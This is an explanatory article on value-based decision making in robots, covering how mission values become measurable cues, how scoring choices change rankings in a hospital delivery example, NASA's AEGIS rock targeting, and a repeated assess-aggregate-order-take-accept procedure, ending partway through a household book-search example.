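# Value-based decision making in robots

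## What a robot chooses between, and what it means to choose by values

Value-based decision making in robots means choosing a robot's next action by how well each option serves things people care about, such as speed, safety or quiet. Designers or operators state these values before the robot sets out, and software on the robot applies them to each choice. The subject draws on robotics, decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and the psychology of human judgement. It matters most outside factories, in homes, hospitals and streets, where engineers cannot foresee every choice and so cannot specify the right answer to each in advance.

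A hospital robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. This delivery is its mission, the job people have given it. Its goal is the state of the world that completes the mission, which here is the medicine being on the ward. Each route the robot could take is an alternative, and the alternatives it is considering at a given moment form the choice set. The people responsible for the mission also want the medicine to arrive soon, nobody to get hurt, and patients to be able to sleep. These are the mission values. The robot either reaches its goal or doesn't, but how well it serves each mission value can vary with the route. A constraint, such as a ban on entering the isolation ward, removes any alternative that violates it from the choice set, however good that alternative is otherwise.

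Olson (2025), in *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics*, borrows a test from the decision analysts Haan and Heer for whether there is anything to decide. A decision problem needs a "gap", the difference between the world as it is and the world as the agent wants it, and at least one "dilemma", something the agent values and does not want to sacrifice in closing the gap. If the medicine is already on the ward, there is no gap and the robot can stay where it is. If every route is equally fast, safe and quiet, there is no dilemma and the robot may as well take the first route it finds. The dilemmas stay the same for the whole mission even though each task brings a new gap, so a hospital can state its values once and have the robot apply them to routes, lifts and waiting places.

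A robot judges values such as safety through cues, because it cannot measure them directly. Each cue is a measurement that scores every alternative on one narrow point, such as the length of a route or the number of people likely to be on it. Statisticians call cues predictors, and AI researchers call them features. In Olson's convention, a higher score always means more of what people want, so a cue that favours nearby rooms gives a room 8.24 metres away a score of −8.24 and one 0.60 metres away a score of −0.60. Scores may also be purely relative, since it is often easier to tell which of two corridors is quieter than to measure how quiet each one is.

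What the robot needs at the end is a preference order, a ranking of the alternatives from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". The ranking has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two alternatives, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, they tie.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Mathematicians call such a ranking a weak ordering. Olson requires completeness because a robot that cannot compare two alternatives cannot call them equal, and transitivity because a circular ranking has no top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers the first of three stamps to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the stamp she started with and 30 cents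 less. A robot with circular preferences over routes, replanning at every junction, could lose battery charge in much the same way.

Both conditions have critics. Completeness can demand more than a choice requires. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four, and a robot that will take only one route has no need to rank the others unless that route is blocked. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to detect. The encyclopedia's example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each neighbouring pair ties, yet the first and last cups plainly differ. Similarly, if a robot treats two corridors as equally quiet whenever its microphone cannot distinguish them, a chain of ties can run from a silent corridor to a noisy one. A designer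 can avoid this by ranking corridors on the recorded numbers, but then differences that may be only measurement error can decide the order.

### Three kinds of decision

Only some of a robot's choices call for values. Olson follows Katsikopoulos, Durbach and Stewart's *When should we use simple decision models?* (2018) in dividing decisions into inference, forecasting and preference. In an inference, the robot works out something that is already true or false, such as whether a trolley is in the corridor. In a forecast, it predicts something that will become true or false, such as whether the lift will come within a minute. In a preference decision, such as whether saving two minutes is worth waking six patients, the answer depends on what somebody values, so a better camera will not settle it.

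Olson distinguishes these decisions by how many rankings could be correct. An inference has one natural ranking, given enough knowledge. A forecast has a few, depending on what the robot assumes about the future. For a preference decision, any ranking could be valid, because each expresses some possible set of values. Four routes can be ranked in 24 ways, or 75 if ties are allowed, and no fact about the corridors makes one ranking the correct one. According to the encyclopedia, preferences are evaluations that belong to a person or group. A delivery robot doesn't lose sleep or fear injury, so the evaluations have to come from people who do, or from those responsible for them. Olson gives this job to the mission designer, who must state human wishes accurately enough for a machine to act on them.

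A designer can write a ranking procedure by hand for every kind of choice only if the robot's world is very small. Olson points out that the work grows quickly, because for each class of alternative it can recognise, the robot would need a separate procedure for every combination of requirements a decision might carry (exactly one route, up to three objects, everything above some standard). A more practical approach is to give the robot values, ways of measuring them and ways of combining the measurements, and let it produce a ranking when it needs one.

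Katsikopoulos and his co-authors associate inference and forecasting with frequently repeated, operational decisions, and preference with more or less one-off strategic decisions that involve many stakeholders. Robots don't fit this division. The hospital robot may choose a route forty times a day, and each choice is still a matter of preference. Repetition improves its forecasts, since it can compare predicted arrival times with actual ones. But the robot can't learn from arrival times that quiet should have outranked speed, though it might learn this from a person, such as a night nurse who complains.

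### A different sense of "value"

"Value" also has another established meaning in robotics. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, the value of a situation is the program's expected total reward from there onwards. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight". Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, use a small grid in which every step subtracts 0.04 from the total reward, one final square adds 1 and another subtracts 1. If the program's moves always succeed, a square from which it must take ten deductions of 0.04 before it receives the reward of 1 has a value of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6.

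That 0.6 depends on a reward that somebody has already fixed. Mission values enter earlier, when people decide what deserves a reward. In Sutton and Barto's mountain-car problem, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill loses one point at every time step until it reaches the goal. The designer of that reward has made timeliness the only value, and the learned "value" of each position is an estimate of the time remaining. One machine can use both senses of "value", since a learned estimate of future reward can serve as a cue, one score among several.

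### Where the approach comes from

People were scoring options against several considerations long before there were robots. In 1772 Joseph Priestley asked Benjamin Franklin for advice on a decision, and Franklin replied with a procedure instead of an answer. Dogan and Yildiz quote it in *Every choice function is pro-con rationalizable*. Priestley was to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, list the reasons for and against, estimate their weights, and strike out groups that balance (say, one reason for and two against) until it was clear which side was heavier. Franklin called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra" and admitted that reasons cannot be weighed with algebraic precision. Olson reads it as an early weighted sum, which multiplies each value's score by its importance and adds the results. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave such numbers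 a firmer basis. They treated an uncertain act as a lottery and defined its expected utility as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability, so an act with a 0.7 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of one worth nothing scores 7. But they derived the utilities from preferences the agent already had, which is little help to a robot that starts with none. From the 1950s, Herbert Simon questioned the assumption that an agent has the time and information to find the best option. His theory of bounded rationality concerns agents that lack both and have to settle for an option that is good enough.

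Simon worked on psychology and computing together, turning accounts of how people decide into algorithms. Alexandra Kirsch pursues the same aim in *A Unifying Computational Model of Decision Making* (2019), which combines several psychological models of heuristics into one procedure that a computer can run. She uses "heuristic" to mean any computational procedure for reaching a decision. In *Kirsch's, and everyone's, bind*, Katsikopoulos (2019) calls the approach invaluable but warns that a model this general may be impossible to refute as psychology and too demanding to calibrate as engineering. The concern about calibration is the one that matters for robots, because somebody has to choose the cues and set the numbers.

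Olson extended Kirsch's model and built it into robot software for a master's thesis, defended at Delft University of Technology in August 2025 before a committee that included Kirsch. In the simulated test, a household robot looks for a book in a four-room apartment, choosing first a room and then the objects in it to inspect. Olson offers this as a proof of concept, and it shows the parts working together. But it does little to test the values. The occupant wants the book quickly, and much of what the robot considers, such as which rooms it has already searched and who has left dirty plates about, bears on the factual question of where the book is.

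The software runs on CoreSense, a robot architecture from a European Union project of the same name that ran from October 2022 to September 2026. The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid coordinated the project, and Delft was one of six partners. The Czech partner's project page, CIIRC CTU's *CoreSense*, puts the budget at about €5.4 million and describes the aim as giving robots a "value-oriented" understanding of their situation, to be demonstrated on drone teams, manufacturing robots and social robots. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official progress report up to March 2025, states that it was still too early to speak of results with immediate impact. PILLAR-Robots, another EU project, leaves more to its robots, which generate their own goals within an architecture that its developers designed to keep those goals in line with human purposes, according to a November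 press release, Universidade da Coruña's *O CITIC da UDC impulsa unha nova xeración de robots* (2026).

### Four routes through a hospital

Suppose the delivery robot has four routes to the ward and has scored each from 0 to 10 on three mission values, where higher is better.

| Route | Timeliness | Safety | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 |

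The robot can start by discarding any route for which another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The routes that remain are called Pareto-optimal. If a fifth route scored 4, 5 and 6, the robot could discard it without considering priorities, because D is safer and equally timely and quiet.

None of the four real routes can be eliminated this way. A is the fastest, B the safest and C the quietest, so each of them beats every other route on at least one value. D is not the best on any value, but it is safer than A (6 against 2), quieter than B (6 against 1) and faster than C (4 against 3). All four routes are therefore Pareto-optimal.

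Whichever two routes the robot compares, each is better than the other on at least one value. The encyclopedia describes a simple rule for combining rankings that never conflict, which is to prefer X to Y if any ranking places X higher. Here, that rule would make the robot prefer A to B for speed and B to A for safety. Treating each conflict as a draw avoids the contradiction, but then all four routes tie, and A's safety score of 2 counts for no more than C being one point behind D on timeliness.

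More accurate scores would not help unless they changed how the options rank on each value. The robot needs to know how much each value matters to the hospital, and perhaps whether any score is too low to accept, however good the others are. The staff might well want A for an urgent drug, B when frail patients are in the corridors, and C at three in the morning. D is neither best nor worst on any value, so whether the robot should ever choose it depends on how the robot combines the scores.

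## Turning mission values into things a robot can measure

Before a robot can give Route A a 2 for safety and Route B a 9, somebody has to decide what those scores measure. Olson leaves most of that work to the mission designer and provides a method for it from de Haan and de Heer. Their gap determines which options count as alternatives (here, ways of getting the medicine to the ward), and their dilemmas determine what the robot scores those options on.

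In *Solving Complex Problems* (2015), de Haan and de Heer observe that people in a group tend to announce a favourite solution and defend it, so the group argues about solutions before anyone has said what the problem is. Their method was meant to correct this habit. Study notes that follow the method, also titled *Solving complex problems*, list what goes wrong when a problem is missing either its wish or its dilemma. A wish without a dilemma allows absurd solutions, such as a factory cutting its emissions by blocking the chimney or a company raising its profit by robbing a bank. Similarly, a hospital that asks only for the medicine to reach the ward has allowed the robot to drive through an operating theatre. If there is a complaint but no wish, nobody can tell what would count as an improvement.

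According to the notes, the most common mistake is to include a possible solution in the problem statement. For example, "How can the robot use the service lift without disturbing the night staff?" rules out every route that doesn't use the lift. In *Policy Analysis of Multi-Actor Systems*, Enserink, Bots and colleagues (2022) suggest asking how to achieve an end without a particular side effect. For the hospital, the question becomes "How can the robot get the medicine to the ward without delay, injury or noise?" This question leaves all four routes open and includes all three mission values.

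### From a value to its parts

People often ask for a means rather than the result they want. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. Enserink and colleagues tell the two apart by asking "why?" until no meaningful answer is left. In their example, a mayor wants more people to use the metro to reduce congestion, and wants less congestion to make the city attractive. When asked why she wants an attractive city, she says only that she is the mayor, which suggests that an attractive city is her fundamental objective.

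Suppose a hospital manager wants the robot to drive slowly so that it can stop before it hits someone. The manager wants to avoid collisions because they hurt people, and needs no further reason. Preventing injury is therefore the purpose, and driving slowly is a means to it. A robot that scored routes on slowness would give a higher score for driving slowly along an empty corridor, where doing so protects nobody. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a set of training slides, makes the same distinction in the agency's own planning: top-level objectives state an organisation's purposes and leave out the means of achieving them.

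Two nurses may both want quiet, but for different reasons. If one wants patients to sleep, noise outside an empty day room is harmless. If the other wants to hear the alarms on the monitors, noise near her desk matters at noon as well as at night. Asking "why?" brings out these differences, but asking it too many times leads to a goal that is too general. Every value in a hospital leads eventually to good health, and according to the study notes, a goal this general brings in criteria that have nothing to do with the problem.

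Olson recommends that the designer work down from the chosen goal using a goal tree, in which each branch breaks a goal into the parts that define it. Enserink and colleagues define "good use of the metro line" as many passengers, a low operating loss and little crowding, then give each part a unit. They measure crowding by the number of times a day that a train holds more than three passengers per square metre. A goal has either no sub-goals or at least two, since a single sub-goal could replace the goal above it. TU Delft's *Application of the technique*, a page from an online course, requires a unit for every goal at the bottom of the tree. Removing "low" or "many" from such a goal leaves a criterion, which for a robot is a cue.

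Under the test in the study notes, a lower goal must define the higher one, not just lead to it. More wind turbines may lead to clean energy, but they don't define it, and a solar farm would score zero on that branch however clean it was. "Uses the service corridor" fails the same test as a part of quiet, because every route through that corridor would score well, even on a night when cleaners were running floor polishers there.

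Goal trees cover only briefly what a value means, while Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, makes this a separate step. In his values hierarchy, a general value leads to norms, which state what respecting the value requires in a given setting, and the norms lead to design requirements specific enough for an engineer to build to. Before working through this hierarchy, the designer has to choose a conception of the value. Privacy, for example, can mean that others don't know something about you, that you control who knows it, or that information stays within the setting where people expect it, as when a doctor but not an employer sees a medical record. A health app based on the first conception would collect as little data as possible and delete it early. One based on the second would let users choose what to share and change their minds, and one based on the third would have rules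 about which data may flow to whom.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farming technology, adds that the steps between the levels are translations, not deductions. Nobody can prove that a requirement follows from a value, but a reviewer can start at the bottom of the hierarchy, with a number in the robot's software, and ask why it is there. If no one can name a norm or value above it, the number probably shouldn't influence the robot's choice.

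### A safety score for the hospital robot

The hospital first has to say whose safety it means, and safety from what. The robot could injure someone in a corridor, damage the medicine, or arrive so late that the patient suffers. If the hospital defines safety as avoiding bodily injury from contact with the robot, harm from a late delivery belongs under timeliness. Another hospital could just as reasonably choose a different definition.

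The norm might be "prefer routes on which the robot is less likely to injure somebody". To turn it into a requirement, the designer needs a measure. Dezfuli, Maggio and Everett, in *Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a summary of a NASA handbook, distinguish three types:

- A natural measure uses an existing unit that directly represents the objective, such as dollars for cost or kilograms for payload.
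- A constructed measure uses a scale that somebody has made up for the purpose, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for how far stakeholders support a project.
- A proxy measures something else that tends to rise and fall with the objective. Attendance at monthly meetings could be a proxy for stakeholder support.

The designer measures safety by the number of close passes, meaning people who will probably come within a metre of the robot. Injuries per trip would be the natural measure, but injuries may be too rare to use. At forty trips a day, the robot makes 14,600 trips a year. If one trip in 100,000 injures somebody, the hospital will wait almost seven years, on average, for a single injury, and far longer to learn which route is the most dangerous. Based on the robot's records of earlier trips, the estimates are 16 close passes on Route A, 2 on B, 10 on C and 8 on D.

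The designer then decides that a route with no close passes should score 10 and one with twenty should score 0. With n close passes, the score is 10 × (20 − n) / 20, so each close pass lowers it by half a point. Route A gets 2, B gets 9, C gets 5 and D gets 6.

These scores count all close passes as equally dangerous. Suppose four of the eight people on Route D are patients with walking frames, and the designer counts each of them as three people. D's count rises from 8 to 16, and its safety score falls from 6 to 2. If Route C passes only staff, it keeps its score of 5 and now ranks as safer than D. The robot's camera can recognise a walking frame, but the weight of three is a constructed measure that someone had to choose.

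Enserink and colleagues warn that a proxy can miss part of what it stands for. A country's death rate partly reflects public health but doesn't capture obesity and other risks that do not kill at once. The number of doctors per thousand people is a worse proxy, because it measures a means to health rather than health itself. Counting close passes also misses part of the danger, since meeting one person at a sharp corner may be more dangerous than passing ten in a wide hall. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Robin Gregory say a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Close passes are understandable and operational, meaning that the hospital can collect the numbers, but they are neither direct nor comprehensive. Injuries per trip is a direct measure, but the hospital can't collect enough injury data to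 use it.

Proxies also make it harder for people to say what they want. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) discusses Keeney and Howard Raiffa's argument that judging the worth of proxies is complex. A nurse who is asked how many seconds of delay she would accept to avoid one close pass has to guess how often a close pass ends in injury before she can weigh the injury against the delay. Only the weighing is a matter of preference; the guess is a forecast, and an engineer with accident data might make a better one.

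In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, the decision maker states preferences only over her objectives, and a model predicts how well each option meets them from whatever measurements are available. This suits robots well because a designer usually has to work with the sensors the machine already carries. But the model needs data linking close passes to injuries, and one hospital is unlikely to have enough.

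### How scoring can change the choice

Adding the scores is only one way to combine them, but it makes some errors easy to see. The three scores for each route add up to 17 for C and 16 for A, B and D, so C ranks first.

Now suppose the designer adds route length as a fourth cue. The robot drives at a steady speed, so each route scores the same on length as on timeliness. The totals become 25 for A, 22 for B, 20 for C and 20 for D, and A wins. Timeliness now counts twice, although nobody at the hospital asked for it to have more weight. Enserink and colleagues give a similar example of a study that scores both nitrogen oxide emissions and the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air.

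One measurement can correctly count under two values. A crowd in the corridor delays the medicine and makes a collision more likely. Delay and injury are separate harms, and a hospital that prevented one would still care about the other. Route length and travel time, however, both describe the same delay, so counting both would count it twice.

The range of the scale matters as much. The designer gave 10 points to a route with no close passes and 0 points to a route with twenty, but could have chosen other limits. The table shows the total score of each route under three choices of limits, with timeliness and quiet unchanged.

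| Close passes that score 10 and 0 | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 16 | C |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 18 | A |
| 2 and 16 | 14 | 17 | 16.3 | 15.7 | B |

The people in the corridors are the same in every row, but the range of the safety scale changes which route is favoured. A wider range brings the safety scores closer together, so A's speed decides the choice. A narrower range spreads them out and favours B. The limits of a scale therefore act as a hidden weight. People need to know what a point of safety stands for before they can say how important safety is. A hospital can't say whether safety is as important as speed until it knows the ranges. Once it does, it can judge whether avoiding twenty close passes is worth as much as going from the slowest acceptable delivery to the fastest.

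The limits in the last row, 2 and 16, are the lowest and highest counts among the four routes. Programmers often set a scale this way because it needs no outside knowledge, but it makes every score depend on which other routes are available. If the robot finds a fifth route through the main entrance, with 30 close passes and a score of 1 for both timeliness and quiet, that route is so poor that the robot will never take it. But the safety scale now runs from 2 to 30, which raises A's safety score from 0 to 5 and C's from 4.3 to 7.1. C's total rises to 19.1 and A's to 19, while B's stays at 17, so the robot switches from B to C.

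In this case the robot could avoid the problem by discarding the fifth route before setting the scale, because B is safer, faster and just as quiet. However, it would keep an extra route that was extremely quiet but otherwise poor, and that route could still stretch the scale for quiet. Fixed limits, which people set before the robot knows its options, avoid the problem, but somebody has to know in advance what a bad corridor looks like.

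Olson still allows relative cues, because corridors are easier to compare than to measure. Some of these cues only rank the alternatives, so Olson converts the ranking into scores by counting how many others each alternative beats. B, D, C and A would get safety scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. B's original three-point lead over D and D's original one-point lead over C would both become one-point leads.

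Relative scores are in some tension with Olson's aim that the later, combined judgement of each alternative be independent of the others, since what matters is the state of the world after the robot has chosen it. If the cues shift when a new route appears, the judgements will normally shift too, because adding or averaging relative scores can't restore independence. A designer who wants independent judgements has to start with absolute cues, at least for the values where a large difference should count for more than a small one.

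### Choosing rocks on Mars

NASA has used this kind of scoring on Mars for a decade. Its Curiosity rover carries ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and measures the rock's composition from the light of the resulting plasma. The laser hits a very small spot, so it needs precise aiming. Scientists on Earth used to pick every target from the rover's pictures, so the rover had to wait for them whenever it stopped somewhere new.

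AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover aim ChemCam on its own. Scientists specify in advance the kind of target they want. After a drive, the software searches the navigation camera's images for candidate targets, rejects those that don't qualify and ranks the rest. It then points ChemCam at the top-ranked target and takes the measurement without waiting for instructions from Earth (Francis and Estlin, 2018, *Automating Science on Mars*). In a second mode, the scientists choose the target and AEGIS corrects the aim. This helps with thin mineral veins, which a command from Earth can narrowly miss.

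The science team began using AEGIS routinely in May 2016. By June 2017 it had directed ChemCam 54 times, according to *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017), and the team was using it after almost every drive when the rover had enough power. NASA had scheduled AEGIS for the Mars 2020 mission, which took the Perseverance rover to Mars.

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, the software picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. Every observation produced usable geochemical data, and the mission lost less time and collected ChemCam data much faster.

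The 93% is strong evidence that a robot can apply preferences that people have already stated. However, the comparison is with untargeted aiming, not with a scientist choosing by hand. The figure also does not measure whether the scientists had asked for the right material. Once they had named a material, the rover had to determine whether a rock was made of it, a factual question whose answer people could check afterwards.

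The material is also a proxy for what the scientists want, which is to learn about Mars. They may learn a great deal from a kind of rock at one site but little more after fifty measurements, and they can then change the specification. The 2017 paper reports that having AEGIS influenced how they planned their exploration, so the scientists who set the robot's preferences also adjusted their plans to what it could do.

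### Whose values count

The scientists who instructed AEGIS shared a purpose, and there were no people on Mars for it to disturb. A hospital robot also affects people who don't give it instructions. Van de Poel distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology or deal with it in person, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without doing either. The pharmacist who loads the robot is a direct stakeholder, while a patient asleep behind a closed door is an indirect one. The patient is probably a better judge than the pharmacist of whether the corridor is quiet.

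TU Delft's course page recommends drawing a separate goal tree for each party, then pooling the goals at the bottom of the trees and removing duplicates. Enserink and colleagues do this for an airport that wants a second runway. The airport's managers care about turnover, the city council about jobs, noise and clean air, and an environmental group about noise and air pollution because of the birds that breed nearby. The combined list has four measures: turnover, new jobs, houses exposed to more than 70 decibels, and emissions of fine particles. The environmental group has little interest in the first two but can accept an analysis that includes them. Pooling works because adding a measure takes nothing away from anyone. The parties still have to agree on how much each measure counts, and a choice that benefits one party may hurt another.

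Van de Poel adds that designers should not accept stated values uncritically. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or sex, but that doesn't justify building discrimination into a machine. He proposes that stakeholders examine the values together, rather than leaving the decision to designers or their clients. He worries that a bargained compromise can reflect who has power. Senior doctors, for example, are more likely to attend the meeting about the robot than patients who will be on the ward for three nights. But people don't need to agree on everything. A nurse and a manager might support the same limit on close passes, the nurse to protect her patients and the manager to avoid lawsuits.

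Discussing values may also change what people want. Suppose the hospital asks nurses and patients to rank the four routes, then has them discuss the values involved, and their rankings change. A robot designed around the first rankings would differ from one designed around the second. The new rankings are not necessarily better. People may have noticed consequences they had missed, or they may have gone along with the most persuasive speaker. A designer can at least ask for their reasons and have them rank the routes again, alone, a few weeks later to see whether the new rankings last.

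Some values become clear only when a machine is in use. Van de Poel's example is Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. People felt that it intruded on them even when it was not recording, so a definition of privacy that covered only information was incomplete. Similarly, patients might feel unsafe when they meet a delivery robot in a dark corridor, even if it never comes close to touching them. The hospital would then have to decide whether "safety" includes feeling safe. If it does, counting close passes is no longer enough, and all four routes need new scores.

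## A decision procedure in repeated steps: assess, aggregate, order, take, accept

Once the hospital has settled what its scores measure, the robot still has to combine the scores, rank the routes, pick one and check whether that route is good enough. If it isn't, the robot needs other routes to consider, or other cues to judge them by. The model in *A Unifying Computational Model of Decision Making* divides this work among a few functions and repeats them until the robot accepts a choice or has nothing left to consider. Olson rebuilt the model for robots, starting from the simplest definition of a decision and adding a function wherever the definition was too loose.

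Olson counts a robot's pick as a decision only if the robot picks from a ranking based on measured values and then accepts what it has picked. The simplest definition of deciding, picking some alternatives from a set, would also include a robot that picks a route at random. It would even include an ice-cream customer who says only that she doesn't want mango, although she still hasn't settled on what to order.

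### The five functions

Suppose the robot has n alternatives and m cues, and the cues bear on k incommensurable values, meaning values for which the robot has no common scale.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ASSESS | The choice set and the current cues | A table of scores with n rows and m columns, one column per cue |
| AGGREGATE | The table from ASSESS | A table with n rows and k columns, one column per incommensurable value (k is never more than m) |
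| ORDER | The table from AGGREGATE | A preference order, with ties allowed |
| TAKE | The choice set and the preference order | A chosen subset of the alternatives |
| ACCEPT | The chosen subset and the table from AGGREGATE | Yes or no |

ASSESS applies every cue to every alternative. Suppose the hospital robot has four cues, which are timeliness, quiet, close passes with staff, and close passes with patients, and it takes off half a point for each close pass.

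| Route | Timeliness | Passing staff | Passing patients | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −6 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −5 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

AGGREGATE combines the columns that share a scale. Here it adds the two middle columns and adds 10, which gives the earlier safety scores of 2, 9, 5 and 6. This reduces the four columns to three, and the robot can now compare routes on timeliness, safety and quiet.

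Aggregation also permanently discards information, so the designer's choice of what to aggregate determines which differences can no longer affect the outcome. Route C passes ten members of staff and no patients. A route that passed five of each would get the same safety score of 5, and no later function could distinguish them on safety. In Olson's example, a robot averages the red, green and blue in each colour into a single intensity. Pure red and pure blue both come out at 85, and at equal opacity they tie under every possible ranking method.

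ORDER turns the remaining columns into one ranking. If it ranks by safety alone, the result is B, D, C, A. If it adds the three scores, C comes first, as before. Olson provides three families of ordering methods: ranking by the most important value first, ranking by how thoroughly each alternative beats the others, and voting methods that treat each value as a voter. The voting methods come from computational social choice, the study of voting rules as algorithms. Kirsch had already proposed this field as a source of ways to combine cues.

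TAKE goes down the ranking and collects alternatives until it has what the decision requires. It can also start at the bottom and eliminate alternatives instead. Because ORDER has already sorted them, TAKE checks each alternative at most once and can often stop early.

Looking at alternatives one at a time makes it hard to judge how well they work together. For example, the two best routes in a hospital may make a poor pair if one is meant as a backup for the other and both depend on the same lift. Olson assigns any condition on the set as a whole to ACCEPT. A designer could also define each alternative as a pair of routes, so that the robot ranks pairs from the start.

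ACCEPT is the stopping rule that determines whether the robot acts on its choice or keeps deliberating. It might require minimum scores, a clear lead over the other alternatives, or the right number of alternatives, or it might accept every choice. Kirsch recommended including guards such as a limit on the number of rounds, but Olson keeps these and any time limits out of ACCEPT because they concern the robot's resources rather than how well an alternative serves anyone's values. A robot that might deliberate too long therefore needs a timer outside the procedure.

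### The loop and how it fails

Two more functions run at the start of each round. UPDATE ALTERNATIVES decides which options to consider next, and UPDATE CUES decides what to score them on. Both work from a description of the problem, which specifies what counts as an alternative and what the final choice must look like. In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
decide(problem):
    alternatives, cues, chosen = empty, empty, empty
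    repeat:
        alternatives = UPDATE_ALTERNATIVES(problem, alternatives, chosen)
        cues         = UPDATE_CUES(problem, cues)
        if alternatives is empty or cues is empty:
            return "no decision"
        scores  = ASSESS(alternatives, cues)
        values  = AGGREGATE(scores)
        ranking = ORDER(values)
        chosen  = TAKE(alternatives, ranking)
        if ACCEPT(chosen, values):
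            return chosen
```

The procedure fails if it runs out of alternatives or cues before any alternative passes ACCEPT. It then returns nothing, even if some of the rejected alternatives were nearly good enough. The robot in *Heuristic Decision-Making for Human-aware Navigation in Domestic Environments* (Kirsch, 2016) had instead carried out its highest-scoring command after a set number of rounds, however low the score. It made an emergency stop only if its safety checks had removed every command. In the hospital, Olson's rule would leave the medicine in the pharmacy until somebody stepped in, while the 2016 rule would send it by the least bad route. A hospital might well want the first rule for a routine delivery and the second for an urgent drug.

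The update functions determine what happens after a rejection. Olson provides three policies for alternatives: keep them all, keep none of them, or keep only those TAKE chose in the last round. Suppose the hospital robot ranks routes by safety and ACCEPT requires a score of at least 3 for quiet. TAKE picks B, which scores 1 for quiet, and ACCEPT rejects it. If the robot keeps all four routes, B comes first again unless the cues have changed. If it keeps none, it loses A, C and D along with B. If it keeps only what it took, only B remains. None of the three policies leads to D, the safest route that is quiet enough.

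The designer could write a fourth policy that drops only the rejected route, since UPDATE ALTERNATIVES receives both the old choice set and the chosen subset. With the existing policies, the robot could instead consider one route per round and never return to a rejected one, but then its choice would depend on the order in which it finds the routes. If it looks at A first, it accepts A, which scores 5 for quiet and only 2 for safety. Each function in this example works correctly, so a designer who tested them separately would not find the problem.

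### What Olson changed

Kirsch had run earlier forms of the loop on simulated robots. In the 2016 version, the alternatives for a robot moving around a kitchen were movement commands such as "forward at this speed" or "turn left". Some small programs proposed commands and others gave each command a vote between 0 and 1. The robot added the votes, weighted by importance, and accepted the top command if its total exceeded 0.4 and beat the runner-up by more than 10%. Otherwise it generated more commands and tried again, up to five times.

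The robot reached every goal. It turned to face its direction of travel without being explicitly instructed to, as a result of the combined votes. The acceptance test rarely saved time, since the median number of rounds was five, the maximum allowed. On one of the four journeys, the robot brushed against furniture more often than a standard navigation method did.

A year later, Kirsch (2017), in *A Modular Approach of Decision-Making in the Context of Robot Navigation*, ran several such loops side by side, each ten times a second, and tested the robot on 32 journeys through an apartment. One journey began in a narrow space with the goal behind the robot. Some of the voting programs discouraged driving backwards, because people find it hard to guess where a reversing robot is going, and their votes were enough to keep the robot from moving. The most elaborate version failed this journey eight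 times out of ten because of how it weighted these votes against progress towards the goal. When Kirsch changed the weights so that the final module considered only progress, the robot completed more journeys overall, but its movements became slightly harder for people to interpret.

The 2017 loop computed one weighted sum per alternative, sorted the alternatives by it and took the first. Kirsch's 2019 version allowed other ways of combining cues, including voting, and put the combining and the ranking into a single function. Olson separated them again for two reasons. First, with four ways to aggregate and three ways to order, a designer can get twelve combinations by writing seven components instead of twelve merged functions. Second, Kirsch's merged function could produce either scores or ranks, so ACCEPT depended on which it received. A requirement of "at least 6" makes sense for a safety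 score but not for a place in a ranking. In Olson's version, ACCEPT always receives scores.

Keeping the functions separate also requires the designer to state which values share a scale. In a merged function, a weight that trades injuries against minutes can go unnoticed among weights that only combine two measurements of delay. With separate functions, anyone inspecting the robot can see how many columns AGGREGATE produces and what went into each.

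Olson's second change was to replace Kirsch's function FIRST, which picks the single best alternative, with TAKE, which can pick several. Many decisions call for more than one alternative, such as which objects in a room to inspect. The change also removed a circularity. In Kirsch's version, UPDATE ALTERNATIVES used the scores from the last round to decide which alternatives to reconsider, so the definition of a decision contained another decision. TAKE can make this selection instead, by keeping the better alternatives and dropping the rest.

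### Looking for a book

In Olson's demonstration, the simulated household robot first chooses one of four rooms to search for the book. It has four cues for choosing a room, each with a validity, the rate at which the cue has pointed to the right answer in the past. Olson supplied these numbers rather than having the robot learn them.

- Visited (validity 0.8) scores a room 1 if the robot has not been there yet and 0 if it has.
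- Habits (0.7) relies on what the robot knows about the two occupants. One leaves dirty plates about and reads in bed, while the other cleans up and reads in the living room.
- Doorway status (0.6) reflects the time it takes to clear a blocked doorway.
- Distance (0.6) favours the nearest room.

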